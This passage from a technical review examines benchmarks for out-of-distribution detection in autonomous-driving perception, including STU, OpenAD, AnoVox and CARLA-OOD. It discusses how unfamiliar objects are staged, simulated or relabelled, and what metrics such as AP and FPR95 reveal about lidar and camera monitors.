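Suppose that a test set contains 100 bins, with these invented results:

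| Detector's training | Boxes on bins | Boxes the monitor accepts | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw a bin | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Saw bins as background, remaining boxes have low confidence | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Saw bins as background, remaining boxes look like pedestrians | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Training on bins as background lowers their class scores, so a confidence method may easily reject the few bins that are still detected, making the monitor look better. But those bins may instead be the ones that most resemble pedestrians, making the monitor look worse. In both cases the detector ignores 80 bins, and the FPR95 doesn't reflect this.

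A monitor can also learn from the unlabelled objects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues took the detector's five most confident boxes in each training sweep that overlapped no known object, and used them as examples of unknowns. On Argoverse 2 this raised AUROC to 81.9%, from 77.2% with rescaled objects. However, the training sweeps contained the same rare classes as the test. Kösel and colleagues note in *ALOOD* that the technique works only if the training set contains OOD objects and the detector can locate them. The gain may therefore not extend to a type of object first encountered in traffic.

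Removing the recordings, as in the nuScenes OOD benchmark, prevents these effects for objects with a void label, but not for objects that nobody labelled. In one validation scene, the monitor correctly flagged a signboard that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. nuScenes has no label for signboards, so the alarm did not count as correct, and any signboards in the training data would have stayed there as background. The size of the effect is also unknown. Measuring it directly would mean testing the same monitors on two detectors, one trained on all of nuScenes and one on the reduced set, but Kösel and colleagues report monitor scores only for the reduced set.

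STU's annotators took a simpler precaution, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets. They marked objects such as lamps and parking meters as "unlabeled" rather than as anomalies, because these appear in the training set but have no class of their own. This leaves fewer test objects, but makes the claim that the remaining ones are new more reliable.

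Void labels can be too coarse as well. SemanticKITTI's catch-all classes don't separate one object from the next, so *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* could score only individual points on them.

### OpenAD: 3D boxes around unfamiliar objects

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds new labels to 2,000 scenes from the validation and test parts of five datasets: Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo. Each scene has sequential camera and lidar data and at least one unusual object that the original annotators had left out. The set has 6,597 unusual and 13,164 common objects in 206 classes, all with 2D and 3D boxes. The unusual objects include loose cement blocks, open manholes and cars with their doors open. None of the real datasets in the inventory above has such 3D boxes.

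A model that processes both images and text selected candidate scenes, which people then filtered. This can find objects that CODA's lidar clusters miss, such as cables lying on the road. A similar model named the objects, and people checked the names. It was right about 90% of the time, but only 65% on 30 difficult samples. The selection may still favour objects that such models recognise. Xia and colleagues report that these models had difficulty identifying open manholes and fallen wires.

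OpenAD tests whether a detector can find and name new objects, and its scoring rule compares the predicted name with the correct one. It does not specify a rule for OOD scores, a detector or a threshold. A tester could supply these, for example by training a detector on nuScenes and using OpenAD's common objects as ID. OpenAD marks each object as "seen" or "unseen" for every source dataset, which would help to select the OOD objects.

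Two problems would remain. The mark records whether a category appeared in a dataset's training set, but objects from a category missing from the labels may still appear in the recordings. The five datasets also use different sensors, so the tester would have to keep only the nuScenes scenes, a fraction of the 2,000, to avoid testing the monitor on a change of lidar.

### Declaring a whole recording unfamiliar

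Researchers can also relabel whole recordings to test for covariate shift. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and treated three other camera datasets, KITTI-360, BDD100K and A2D2, as outliers. All four datasets share the same 19 classes, but the outlier sets differ from Cityscapes in location, camera or labelling rules, so a high AUROC wouldn't show which difference the monitor had detected.

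It is also unclear whether the monitor should raise an alarm on them. Henriksson and colleagues propose a second test, in which a dataset counts as in-distribution if some threshold keeps the model's error measure at or below 15% while accepting at least half of the pixels. Under this test, images of streets in another country can count as in-distribution.

Bad weather is a more useful shift to test, because it degrades some sensors more than others. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses K-Radar, a set of real camera, lidar and radar recordings made in rain, sleet, snow and fog, by day and night. The benchmark has about 1,400 frames for training and 1,300 for testing, each with one second of recording before and after it. It labels whether each sensor observes each object fully, partly or not at all. Such labels could be useful for a monitor on a vehicle with several sensors,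 since fog that hides a car from the camera may leave it visible to radar.

ObsDriveBench tests models that answer questions about images. It converts the lidar and radar data into top-down images and has over 13,000 multiple-choice test questions. It has no ID and OOD labels, no OOD scores and no deliberately chosen unfamiliar objects. Its training split also contains bad weather, so a tester would have to go back to K-Radar, train a detector only on clear-weather recordings and treat the rest as OOD.

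The results also show why a cautious answer is weak evidence of good monitoring. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model, chose the right visibility level in only 12.2% of questions but the right fallback action, which was usually a cautious one, in 99.6%. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score just as well on a test set that contained only bad weather.

The visibility labels need an independent check before anyone scores a monitor against them. Other models drafted the labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined them. Gemini then had the best visibility score of the 14 models that Yan and colleagues had not trained. But people with a technical background verified the questions, which reduces the risk that the labels are biased towards Gemini's judgements.

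## Staged and found obstacles: recording unfamiliar objects on real roads

A relabelled dataset contains only the objects its drivers happened to pass, and many of those also appear in the training recordings. A research team can avoid both problems by choosing an object missing from the training data, placing it on a road and driving towards it. The sensor data are real, and the team knows which object is unfamiliar. But the work is slow, objects on a road can endanger traffic, and the team itself decides what counts as unfamiliar to the perception model.

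### Camera-only forerunners

Lost and Found (2016), one of the first benchmarks of this kind, contains stereo camera recordings of around 40 kinds of object placed on streets. Several later benchmarks build on these recordings. Fishyscapes, for example, uses 375 of the images, with a single label for all the unfamiliar objects. Its second part consists of Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in.

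SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) combined 110 photographs from the web with 412 images of obstacles staged on nine streets. The web is an easy source of scenes that nobody could safely stage, but the photographs come from many different cameras. Street Obstacle Sequences (2022) has 20 video sequences, also from nine streets. It gives each object its own mask and includes distances, so a tester can follow one object as the car approaches. None of these four benchmarks includes lidar data.

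### How the STU team put objects on the road

STU defines an anomaly as an object that is absent from the training data and could endanger the vehicle or its passengers, especially one on the driving surface. The definition excludes crashes and strange driving. Nekrasov and colleagues cite the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which linked road debris to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

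Their vehicle carried eight cameras, which together covered 360 degrees, and a 128-beam lidar that made ten sweeps a second. They recorded 70 sequences with anomalies, 68 of which they staged. For the other two, they drove on public roads for several hours and marked the moments when an object appeared, such as a bucket on a highway.

Staging the obstacles took four people. One spotter stood at each end of a quiet, low-speed road, a third person handled the objects and the fourth drove. When the spotters signalled that the road was clear, the third person put the object down and the driver began recording while driving at no more than 50 km/h. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object immediately.

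This procedure protects other road users but limits what the data can include. The objects have to be quick to remove, which rules out a fallen tree or a concrete block. Because recording stops when a vehicle approaches, the staged scenes can't show traffic swerving around a ladder or a moving van half hiding it.

Finding objects avoids these restrictions but takes longer. If the "several hours" of driving that produced two finds means six, 70 finds would take about 210 hours at the same rate. Two finds are far too few to estimate a rate, but the rough figure suggests a company with a fleet could collect such a set without staging anything.

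### Choosing the objects and labelling the rest

To find objects that were new to the model, Nekrasov and colleagues examined the catch-all classes in their training data ("other-object") and in nuScenes (debris and "pushable or pullable"). They then chose objects that appeared in none of these classes, including chairs, brooms, stuffed animals, balloons, umbrellas, yoga mats, ladders, car seats and a surfboard.

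This check is more careful than those in most benchmarks, although some choices are borderline. The staged objects include indoor rubbish bins and pots, while the "other-object" class in SemanticKITTI includes outdoor rubbish bins and small pots. Lidar records shape, and indoor and outdoor bins can have nearly the same shape.

The annotators labeled vehicles, pedestrians and road infrastructure as inliers, and the unfamiliar objects as outliers. A third label, "unlabeled", covers points that the scoring ignores, including those on the lamps and parking meters mentioned earlier. If a monitor raises an alarm at every parking meter, its score on STU therefore doesn't drop, even though those alarms would be a nuisance in a city.

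According to the STU paper's supplement, 0.03% of points are anomalous and 36.9% are inliers, which leaves about 63% unscored. Some of the unscored points probably lie beyond the benchmark's 50 m limit, and annotators could also mark a larger area as unlabeled when they were unsure.

The team also checked its first monitors' alarms to find street furniture that the annotators had missed, and changed those labels to "unlabeled". This corrected real mistakes, but it may slightly favour those monitors, because it removed only false alarms that they had raised.

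Three annotators each worked eight hours a week for several months. A segmentation model produced draft labels for each sequence, and an annotator then spent about four hours on a first pass and two more on refining them. At that rate, the 70 sequences took about 420 hours. They contain 9,982 sweeps, or just under 17 minutes of driving, so each minute took about 25 hours to label.

The benchmark uses 19 of the sequences for validation and the other 51 for its private test set, so developers can't tune a monitor against the test answers.

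### Why the first scores were so low

The first five monitors use Mask4Former-3D, a lidar segmentation model. The deep ensemble uses three copies, and MC Dropout, the random-switching method, makes 50 passes through part of one copy. Max Logit uses the highest raw class score. RbA gives a high OOD score to points that the model assigns to no known class. The void classifier learns an extra class from the unlabelled objects in the training data, so it is the only one of the five that trains on examples of unknowns.

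The table gives their results on the test set. FPR95 treats OOD as the positive class. An object counts as found if a predicted cluster of points overlaps it by more than half.

| Monitor | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 86.74% | 58.05% | 5.17% | 16.8% | 12 |
| Void classifier | 85.99% | 78.60% | 3.92% | 17.6% | 18 |
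| Max Logit | 84.53% | 81.49% | 0.95% | 26.1% | 89 |
| RbA | 66.38% | 100.0% | 0.81% | 24.0% | 57 |
| MC Dropout | 61.51% | 82.37% | 0.11% | 2.3% | 57 |

As on the validation set, AP is far below AUROC because anomalous points are rare. Suppose a sweep has 100,000 points, 50 of them anomalous. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, the deep ensemble has to flag 58.05% of the normal ones, or about 58,000, so fewer than one flagged point in a thousand is anomalous.

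A stricter threshold helps, but not enough. To catch half of the anomalous points with 50% precision, a monitor can flag at most 25 normal points, or 0.025% of them. AP therefore depends on the few highest-scoring points, and any common mistake, such as flagging every kerb edge, can put many normal points among them.

The last column of the table comes from two published measures. Let TP be the number of objects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false objects. Recall is R = TP / (TP + FN), and recognition quality is RQ = TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN). Rearranging them gives:

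FP / TP = 2/RQ − 1 − 1/R

Max Logit has a recognition quality (RQ) of 2.13% and a recall (R) of 26.14%, which works out to 89 false objects for each real one it finds. It finds the most real objects of the five methods, but that many false objects would make it useless in traffic. The deep ensemble finds fewer real objects, with about 12 false ones for each.

On camera benchmarks, by contrast, Max Logit does better than deep ensembles. Nekrasov and colleagues link this difference to the overconfidence of their lidar models. In one example, the model labels a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty. The three copies in an ensemble may each be confident but predict different labels, and the ensemble can detect that disagreement.

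The ensemble's AP also varied with object size and distance. It was 14.35% on sequences with large objects and 2.50% on those with small ones. It fell from 8.49% at 10 to 20 m to 0.38% at 30 to 40 m and 0.03% at 40 to 50 m. Part of this drop with distance is automatic, since distant objects return fewer points and AP falls when anomalies become rarer, but an AP of 0.03% is still too low to be of practical use.

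### Training on lumps of road

The largest gains since then came from training on artificial anomalies. A team at the University of Melbourne published two such methods. The first, REL, appeared in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* in November 2025. It takes a random patch of road from a training sweep, pulls its points together towards the sensor and lifts them by 25 to 75 cm. This makes a compact lump with a point density typical of the scene, and the network learns to separate such lumps from everything else.

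The second, NDP, followed in April 2026 in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It shapes the lumps with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics, which makes them more varied. It also uses the unlabelled training objects as less certain examples of unknowns. It then multiplies each point's OOD score by a learned weight, meant to correct for classes such as road having far more points than classes such as bicycle.

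LIDO, by Mosco and colleagues, trains without anomalies of any kind. It learns a typical feature vector for each known class and gives a high anomaly score to points that resemble none of them. A second part of the network learns to produce long feature vectors for known classes, so a short vector also raises the score.

| Monitor | Examples of unknowns in training | AP, validation | AP, test | FPR95, validation | FPR95, test | Objects found, validation | Objects found, test |
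|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | None | 6.94% | 5.17% | 37.34% | 58.05% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| LIDO | None | 27.53% | 14.99% | 34.86% | 34.29% | – | – |
| REL | Lumps | 10.68% | 10.17% | 9.60% | 21.69% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| NDP | Lumps and unlabelled objects | 74.24% | 61.31% | 1.43% | 3.30% | 50.5% | 25.6% |

NDP is clearly better than the other methods at detecting anomalous points. In the sweep with 50 anomalous points, it would flag about 3,300 normal points to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, while the ensemble would flag 58,000. On the test set, the formula above gives about 1.5 false objects for each real one NDP finds, compared with 13 for REL. The Melbourne team describes NDP's test AP as more than ten times the previous best, but that comparison leaves out REL, the team's own earlier method. NDP's AP is six times that of REL and four times that of LIDO.

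NDP's results are less impressive at the object level, where it finds only a quarter of the test objects, fewer than REL. The overlap rule may be part of the reason. It counts a cluster covering four points of a ten-point object as a miss, although four points could be enough to make a vehicle brake. The team reports small errors at the edges of objects.

The test figures are more trustworthy than the validation figures. NDP found half of the validation objects but only a quarter of the test objects, while the ensemble's share hardly changed. The Melbourne team compared settings on the validation set, and changing just one setting moved NDP's AP between 68.0% and 74.2%, so NDP was probably tuned somewhat to those sequences. The validation baselines are also doubtful. According to the STU supplement, they come from three sequences, but later papers print them beside results from all 19.

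It is unclear why NDP does so much better than REL. Both networks produce one set of raw scores for known classes and another for unknowns. Let r be the sum of the exponentials of the unknown scores divided by that of the known scores. REL's OOD score is log r, and NDP's is log(1 + r) multiplied by the learned weight. Both expressions rise with r, so they rank points identically if the weight is constant. Yet NDP without its weight still had a validation AP of 58.69%, against 10.68% for REL. The cause must therefore lie in the training, perhaps in the more varied lumps, but neither paper trains the same network on both kinds of lump.

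The lumps clearly matter, because when the Melbourne team trained the two networks only on unlabelled objects, validation AP was 1.52% for REL and 2.09% for NDP. The lumps may also suit STU particularly well, because its anomalies are mostly objects standing on a road. On the relabelled classes of SemanticKITTI, which include roadside objects such as benches and bins, NDP's FPR95 was 10.4%, three times its figure on STU. Those classes are not simply harder to detect, since Max Logit did much better on SemanticKITTI than on STU.

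Training a monitor can also damage the perception model. The void classifier cut the model's segmentation quality on ordinary STU scenes from 52.7% to 27.0%. REL lowered it to 49.0%, and NDP only to 52.4%.

### Do the cameras and sequences help?

The first STU monitors used single lidar sweeps, although the benchmark also supplies images and temporal order. As a control, Nekrasov and colleagues ran four camera-only monitors on the front camera and scored them on the lidar points in its view. Their AP was between 26.6% and 37.1%, far above the lidar monitors', but their FPR95 was 62% to 78%. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because they cover different parts of the scene, but images seem to make some anomalies easy to recognise. The FPR95 is high partly because Cityscapes has no label for some things that count as familiar in STU, such as parking areas.

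Zhang and colleagues used all eight cameras. Their method, ReinSeg, starts from LIDO and adds information from the images to each lidar point's features. Only part of its gain over LIDO came from the images, as their own control tests show:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| LIDO, trained on SemanticKITTI | 27.54% | 34.85% |
| LIDO adapted to ordinary STU recordings | 30.02% | 12.87% |
| The same with extra layers, no images | 32.99% | 11.58% |
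| The same with a learned constant in place of images | 33.48% | 10.71% |
| Full method with eight cameras | 35.67% | 10.61% |

Real images raised AP by 2.2 points and lowered FPR95 by 0.1 points compared with the learned constant. Most of the improvement came from adapting the network to STU's lidar and roads. Images from elsewhere on the same drive still gave an AP of 34.96%, so the network probably learns more about the type of street than about the object in front of the car.

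ReinSeg's low image resolution may explain this. It reduces each image to a 14 by 8 grid. For a camera with a 60-degree view, one cell is more than 4 degrees wide, or about 2.2 m at 30 m, while most STU objects are less than a metre high. ReinSeg is therefore a weak test of how much the cameras could contribute. NDP, which uses no images, has twice ReinSeg's validation AP, although it also trains on artificial anomalies in the point cloud.

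The sequences remain largely unused. REL, NDP, LIDO and ReinSeg score one moment at a time, and the Melbourne team lists combining sensors and using information over time as future work. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) reports the usual STU measures and adds a diagnostic set for continuous scenes, with 500 frames from 19 windows.

### What staged scenes leave out

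The 51 test sequences come from only six streets. Mosco and colleagues also object that the scenes are simple and contain few anomalies. They count 1,965 appearances of anomalous objects, probably across the 1,960 validation sweeps, which would be about one per sweep.

Nekrasov and colleagues describe a small gap between STU and SemanticKITTI, its main source of training data, while Mosco and colleagues call the gap severe because STU's lidar is denser. The STU results support the second view for models trained only on SemanticKITTI. Mask4Former-3D's segmentation quality was 61.9% on SemanticKITTI and 42.8% on ordinary STU scenes. Adding recordings from similar vehicles and roads to the training data raised the STU figure to 52.7%. The averages cover slightly different classes, but the gap is too large to ignore. Some false alarms on STU may therefore be caused by the denser lidar.

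Entrants deal with this gap in different ways. LIDO trains only on SemanticKITTI, REL adds one ordinary STU sequence, and ReinSeg adapts to both ordinary STU sequences, including the one Nekrasov and colleagues reserved for checking performance on familiar classes. Differences in score can therefore reflect the training data as much as the method.

The choice of objects also limits the conclusions. Most are household goods, and the staged objects named in the supplement do not include tyres, planks or branches. The labels do not distinguish between degrees of danger. A balloon and a ladder are both labelled as anomalies, but braking hard for a balloon on a busy road may cause an accident.

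Low speed and short range also limit the test. The annotators labelled objects up to 150 m away, but the benchmark scores only the first 50 m because SemanticKITTI's labels end there. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 113 m from 120 km/h. A range of 50 m is enough up to roughly 73 km/h. STU can test a monitor for city streets, but an alarm at 50 m would come too late on a fast highway, such as the one where the team found the bucket.

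The benchmark also leaves out objects with fewer than five lidar points, so a monitor isn't penalised for missing them. The cutoff is reasonable for comparing segmentation methods, since two points are too few to outline an object meaningfully, but it removes the small and distant objects that a vehicle most needs to detect early. The lidar's 128 beams cover 45 degrees, so at 50 m neighbouring beams are about 31 cm apart and a bucket may reflect only one of them.

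The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* says STU better balances coverage and realism because it combines staged and found objects. That is generous, since only two of STU's 70 sequences show found objects. STU does not report a separate score for those two, and a monitor could fail on both with little effect on its average.

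## Simulated and altered data: exact labels at the price of realism

STU's annotators spent about 25 hours labelling each minute of driving, and the objects they chose as anomalies might still appear unlabelled in the training recordings. A driving simulator avoids both problems because it places every object itself. It can export the correct label for each pixel and lidar point, and it can generate training drives that contain no anomalies. Testers can also simulate events that nobody would stage in real life, such as a car hitting a cow on a busy road at sunset.

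Simulated sensor data only approximate real data, so some testers alter real recordings instead, for example by adding an object or artificial fog. This keeps most of the scene real, but the alteration can leave traces that a monitor detects instead of the added object or fog.

### How AnoVox defines normality

Many anomaly benchmarks define normality by a list of classes, usually that of Cityscapes. For AnoVox, Bogdoll and colleagues argue that the training data should define it instead. They divide normality into three parts:

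| Part | What it covers | In the AnoVox training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | The recording car, its sensors and its driving style | One car model with preset sensor layouts, driven by CARLA's software |
| Domain | Places, weather and time of day | Eight towns at noon or sunset, in dry, wet or rainy conditions |
| Physical entities | Other road users and how they behave | CARLA's standard vehicles and pedestrians |

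Including the ego vehicle is unusual but sensible, because a familiar street looks different from a higher camera, and a car that follows too closely changes what happens around it.

Each drive lasts 20 seconds and is recorded at 10 frames per second, for a total of 200 frames. In a test drive, the car meets an anomaly somewhere along its route. The traffic lights on the route stay green so that the car reaches the anomaly in time, and the two can collide under the simulated physics.

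The benchmark has 178 content anomalies (unfamiliar things in a scene): 53 household items, 33 animals, 67 "special" objects such as statues and Pokémon figures, 12 natural objects such as rocks, 9 large falling objects and 4 flying ones, including a hot-air balloon. The software automatically places the first three groups near the centre of a lane. The other 25 objects have to be placed by hand in open areas.

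AnoVox includes only one temporal anomaly (an unfamiliar course of events), in which the car ahead brakes suddenly. Bogdoll and colleagues included only one because each such event takes a lot of engineering. They removed drives in which other vehicles braked hard from the training data, so the manoeuvre is new to a monitor trained on it. But they also call the manoeuvre very typical of everyday traffic. A monitor trained on real drives should probably treat it as normal, which would count as a miss on AnoVox.

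Even a simulator produces unplanned events. Other cars got stuck behind the strange objects, so the team wrote software to reroute them. The rerouted cars drove in a way that never occurs in the training data, so the team labeled them separately so that testers can exclude them. The team also deleted test drives in which CARLA's imperfect drivers caused collisions with pedestrians.

### Comparing camera and lidar in voxels

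A camera monitor scores pixels and a lidar monitor scores points, so their results are hard to compare. AnoVox converts both to voxels, small cubes of space. The standard grid covers 100 by 100 by 64 m with cubes half a metre wide. Lidar points already have positions in space, but each pixel needs a distance, which AnoVox takes from the simulator. A voxel gets the label of the point nearest its centre.

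Bogdoll and colleagues tested a camera monitor, RbA, and a lidar monitor, REAL, both trained without anomalies. RbA, which also appeared among the first STU results, had an AUROC of 57.3% and an AP of 0.7%. REAL, which learns an extra "unknown" output, had 43.3% and 0.14%. Bogdoll and colleagues attribute these poor results partly to the anomalies being small and absent from many frames. They also point out that the same renderer produces the anomalies and the background, so a monitor can't detect anomalies by a difference in image style.

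A bachelor thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology shows how much the voxels themselves affect the scores. Roessler (2023), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection on Camera and Lidar Data with 3D Voxel Representation*, scored the same predictions before and after conversion. The best camera model on images, a version of RbA trained on 19,130 frames, had these results:

| | Images | Voxels |
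|---|---|---|
| Share of anomalous samples | 4.159% | 0.14% |
| AP | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| AUROC | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| FPR95 (OOD positive) | 98.3% | 95.2% |

AP falls by 24 points from images to voxels, mainly because anomalies make up a smaller share of voxels than of pixels. A box at 5 m covers about a hundred times as many pixels as the same box at 50 m, but roughly the same number of voxels, so a nearby anomaly can fill much of the image while occupying very little of the grid. The monitor does not become worse at telling anomalies from normal things. AUROC and FPR95 improve slightly, and since the chance level of AP roughly equals the share of anomalies, AP is about six times better than chance on images and seven times better on voxels.

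The conversion can also remove a small anomaly from the labels, if the anomaly is never nearest to the centre of a voxel. Roessler tried voxels 20 cm wide, which raised the anomalous share to 0.19% and AP to 1.5%. Averaging the scores within each voxel, instead of taking the score nearest its centre, made almost no difference.

The camera results are also for a monitor that is given the simulator's exact distances, which no real camera has. Roessler tried to estimate the distances with ZoeDepth, a network trained on real KITTI images. In one example, the estimates matched only 429 of the 16,010 correct voxels, none of them in the anomaly.

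The lidar results are even less useful for a comparison. Roessler found that REAL's scores looked random and suspected that a changed software library had disrupted its training. An AP of 0.14% is what random scores would produce when 0.14% of voxels are anomalous. Roessler also found a possible error in the code that matches the two grids. The error changed one camera model's results by less than 0.75%, but Roessler had no time to repeat the rest.

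These problems probably affect the published AnoVox results too. Roessler is one of AnoVox's authors, and the camera figures in the AnoVox paper match a model's results in the thesis, including the separate results for large, medium and small objects. Roessler tested that model on ten drives, with an anomaly in view in 340 of 1,850 frames. The model was also the weakest of three versions of RbA, and the best version had twice its AP. AnoVox contains 1,228 drives, so the low scores are so far only weak evidence of how hard the full benchmark is.

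### CARLA-OOD and Feature Mixing

*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* presents a small simulated test set, CARLA-OOD, and a training method, Feature Mixing. The team objects to benchmarks that relabel vehicles in real recordings as unknown, because vehicles are common and the model has seen them in training.

The team trained and validated its models on 7,000 frames from KITTI-CARLA, a simulated dataset with a camera and a 64-beam lidar. CARLA-OOD uses the same sensor layout and has 245 pairs of images and lidar sweeps, with 34 kinds of object placed in front of the car. Every pair contains at least one of these objects, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a monitor raises an alarm on a clear road. Two of the five test towns don't appear in the training frames, so the scenery there differs from training as well as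 the objects.

Feature Mixing creates artificial unknowns inside the network, in three steps:

1. One network turns the camera image into features and another does the same for the lidar data.
2. At each location, the program swaps N randomly chosen camera features with N lidar features (N = 10 for segmentation).
3. Training rewards the model for being uncertain about the mixture. It does this by maximising the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when all known classes have the same probability p_k.

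A mixture provably lies at most √(2N) · δ from the original features, where δ is the largest difference between any camera feature and any lidar feature. For N = 10, this is about 4.5δ. The swap takes 0.013 seconds, compared with 4.81 seconds for NP-Mix, an earlier method that searches for neighbouring examples.

The table compares four ways of training the same camera and lidar model. Mixup blends the features of two random samples. In the two real datasets, the unknown objects are vehicles.

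| Training | FPR95, SemanticKITTI | FPR95, nuScenes | FPR95, CARLA-OOD | AP, SemanticKITTI | AP, nuScenes | AP, CARLA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artificial unknowns | 53.4% | 47.6% | 98.8% | 46.0% | 26.4% | 20.6% |
| Mixup | 52.0% | 42.9% | 99.2% | 48.1% | 27.9% | 9.0% |
| NP-Mix | 48.6% | 41.7% | 41.8% | 56.9% | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| Feature Mixing | 38.1% | 40.5% | 25.9% | 58.7% | 38.8% | 33.4% |

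Feature Mixing came first and NP-Mix second on all three datasets, so the two best methods in simulation were also the two best on real recordings. But Feature Mixing's gain was much larger in simulation. It lowered FPR95 by 73 points on CARLA-OOD, compared with 15 on SemanticKITTI and 7 on nuScenes. Some of that difference may come from the unknown objects, which are vehicles in the real tests and obstacles in the simulated one.

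### Labelling danger instead of novelty

Neither AnoVox nor CARLA-OOD distinguishes a harmless unknown object from one the car is about to hit. *Detecting What Matters* trains a detector to make this distinction regardless of what the object is. The detector takes a camera image, a lidar sweep, and the car's speed and steering angle, and draws 3D boxes labelled "harmful" or "harmless".

The labels come from a danger zone in front of the car. The zone turns with the steering wheel, and its length in metres is twice the car's speed in metres per second, plus a fixed safety distance. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The same object can therefore be harmful at 6.6 m/s and harmless at 1.4 m/s, even if it is closer at the lower speed.

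The rule suits city streets better than motorways. At 50 km/h, the zone is about 28 m long before adding the safety distance, which matches the stopping distance calculated earlier for STU. At 120 km/h, it is about 67 m, but the car needs 113 m to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The rule also ignores what an object is made of and where it is about to move, so it treats a shopping bag and a container in the same lane as equally harmful, and a pedestrian about to step into the lane as harmless.

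The team trained the detector on 33,802 simulated frames and tested it on 6,351 frames with 11 new kinds of object. The results use mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP over several limits on the distance between the predicted and the correct box:

| Objects | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, validation set | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| New, counting every unmatched box as an error | 0.65 | 0.34 |
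| New, ignoring unmatched boxes | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The detector finds new objects in its path fairly well. The large drop for harmless objects comes from boxes that match no labelled object, most of which the detector labels harmless. When it confuses the two labels, it most often calls an object harmful one or two frames (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) too early, which is a fairly safe mistake.

The study tests detection rather than monitoring, because the detector produces no OOD score. Some of the 11 kinds of object may not be new, since they include mailboxes and cardboard boxes, which Roessler found in the ordinary scenery of CARLA training data. The team chose objects that were not in its own training set, but anyone who builds a set of novel objects should also check whether the simulator's maps already contain them.

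### Objects inserted into real point clouds

An early benchmark for lidar detectors combined simulated and real objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) collected the lidar points of unfamiliar objects and added them to real KITTI sweeps. The detector, PointPillars, had been trained to detect only cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

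Each inserted object was placed in a random direction but at its original distance from the sensor, so its points had the right density for that distance. An object stayed in the test only if the detector mistook it for a known class with a confidence above 0.3 and did not change its predictions for the other objects. Every unknown object therefore had a box that a monitor could score, whereas most unknown objects in the nuScenes benchmark had none. However, the test ignores objects that the detector misses, and another detector would need a different test set.

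The objects came from four sources: CARLA, KITTI objects that annotators had marked to be ignored, background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians (such as bike racks and potted plants), and unusual vehicles from Waymo (such as diggers). The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Monitor | CARLA | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
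| Softmax confidence | 96.0% (10.4%) | 95.6% (21.2%) | 82.8% (36.4%) | 83.2% (52.2%) |
| Entropy of the prediction | 85.3% (35.6%) | 78.7% (41.7%) | 86.9% (29.7%) | 80.6% (53.7%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.3% (37.5%) | 86.3% (54.4%) | 72.5% (59.5%) | 88.3% (43.5%) |
| Normalizing flow | 93.6% (19.9%) | 85.8% (31.2%) | 91.7% (16.3%) | 85.4% (33.0%) |

A normalizing flow is a density method that learns to map the detector's features to a simple distribution. Its AUROC over all sources together was 90.3%, about the same as the 90.0% for softmax confidence.

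The separate results matter more, because a developer who tested only with CARLA objects would choose softmax confidence, which has an FPR95 of 10.4% on those objects but 52.2% on the Waymo vehicles. The mix of objects seems to matter at least as much as whether they are simulated, since softmax confidence also did best on the ignored KITTI objects, which are real. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single method works consistently well and suggest combining several.

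### Altered images and foundation models

Camera images are easier to alter than lidar data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses altered and real images together. It compares features from four vision foundation models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) for monitors that score whole images. These models are networks trained on large, varied image collections for use in many tasks.

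Such a monitor does not need access to the vehicle's perception model. The foundation model turns each Cityscapes training image into a feature vector, and a second method learns how those vectors are distributed. The simplest method takes the average vector f̄ and scores a new image with vector f by the cosine of the angle between them:

c(f) = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

A low value means the image is unfamiliar. Of the other four methods, one averages the similarity to every training image, one learns a boundary around the training data (a one-class support vector machine), one fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and one trains a normalizing flow.

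The test sets separate different kinds of shift:

| Shift | Altered images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | Objects painted into Cityscapes by a generative model | Lost and Found |
| Weather and light | Cityscapes with artificial fog, rain or lens flare | ACDC, with fog, night, rain and snow |
| Both | – | SegmentMeIfYouCan and the Indian Driving Dataset |

The two tests with new objects have opposite weaknesses. The altered images show the same streets as the familiar ones, so a monitor can't tell them apart by location, but the generative model may leave traces that a monitor could detect. Lost and Found has real objects on other streets, so a monitor that scores whole images could recognise the images as different even if the road were empty. Good results on both tests are therefore more convincing than good results on only one. Testing on both artificial and real fog can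 serve as a similar check.

Keser and colleagues report that monitors combining foundation-model features with a density method detected OOD images better than established methods, and that they flagged images on which a segmentation model was more likely to make mistakes. The study covers only whole-image detection on camera data, so it doesn't show whether such a monitor could locate an unfamiliar object.

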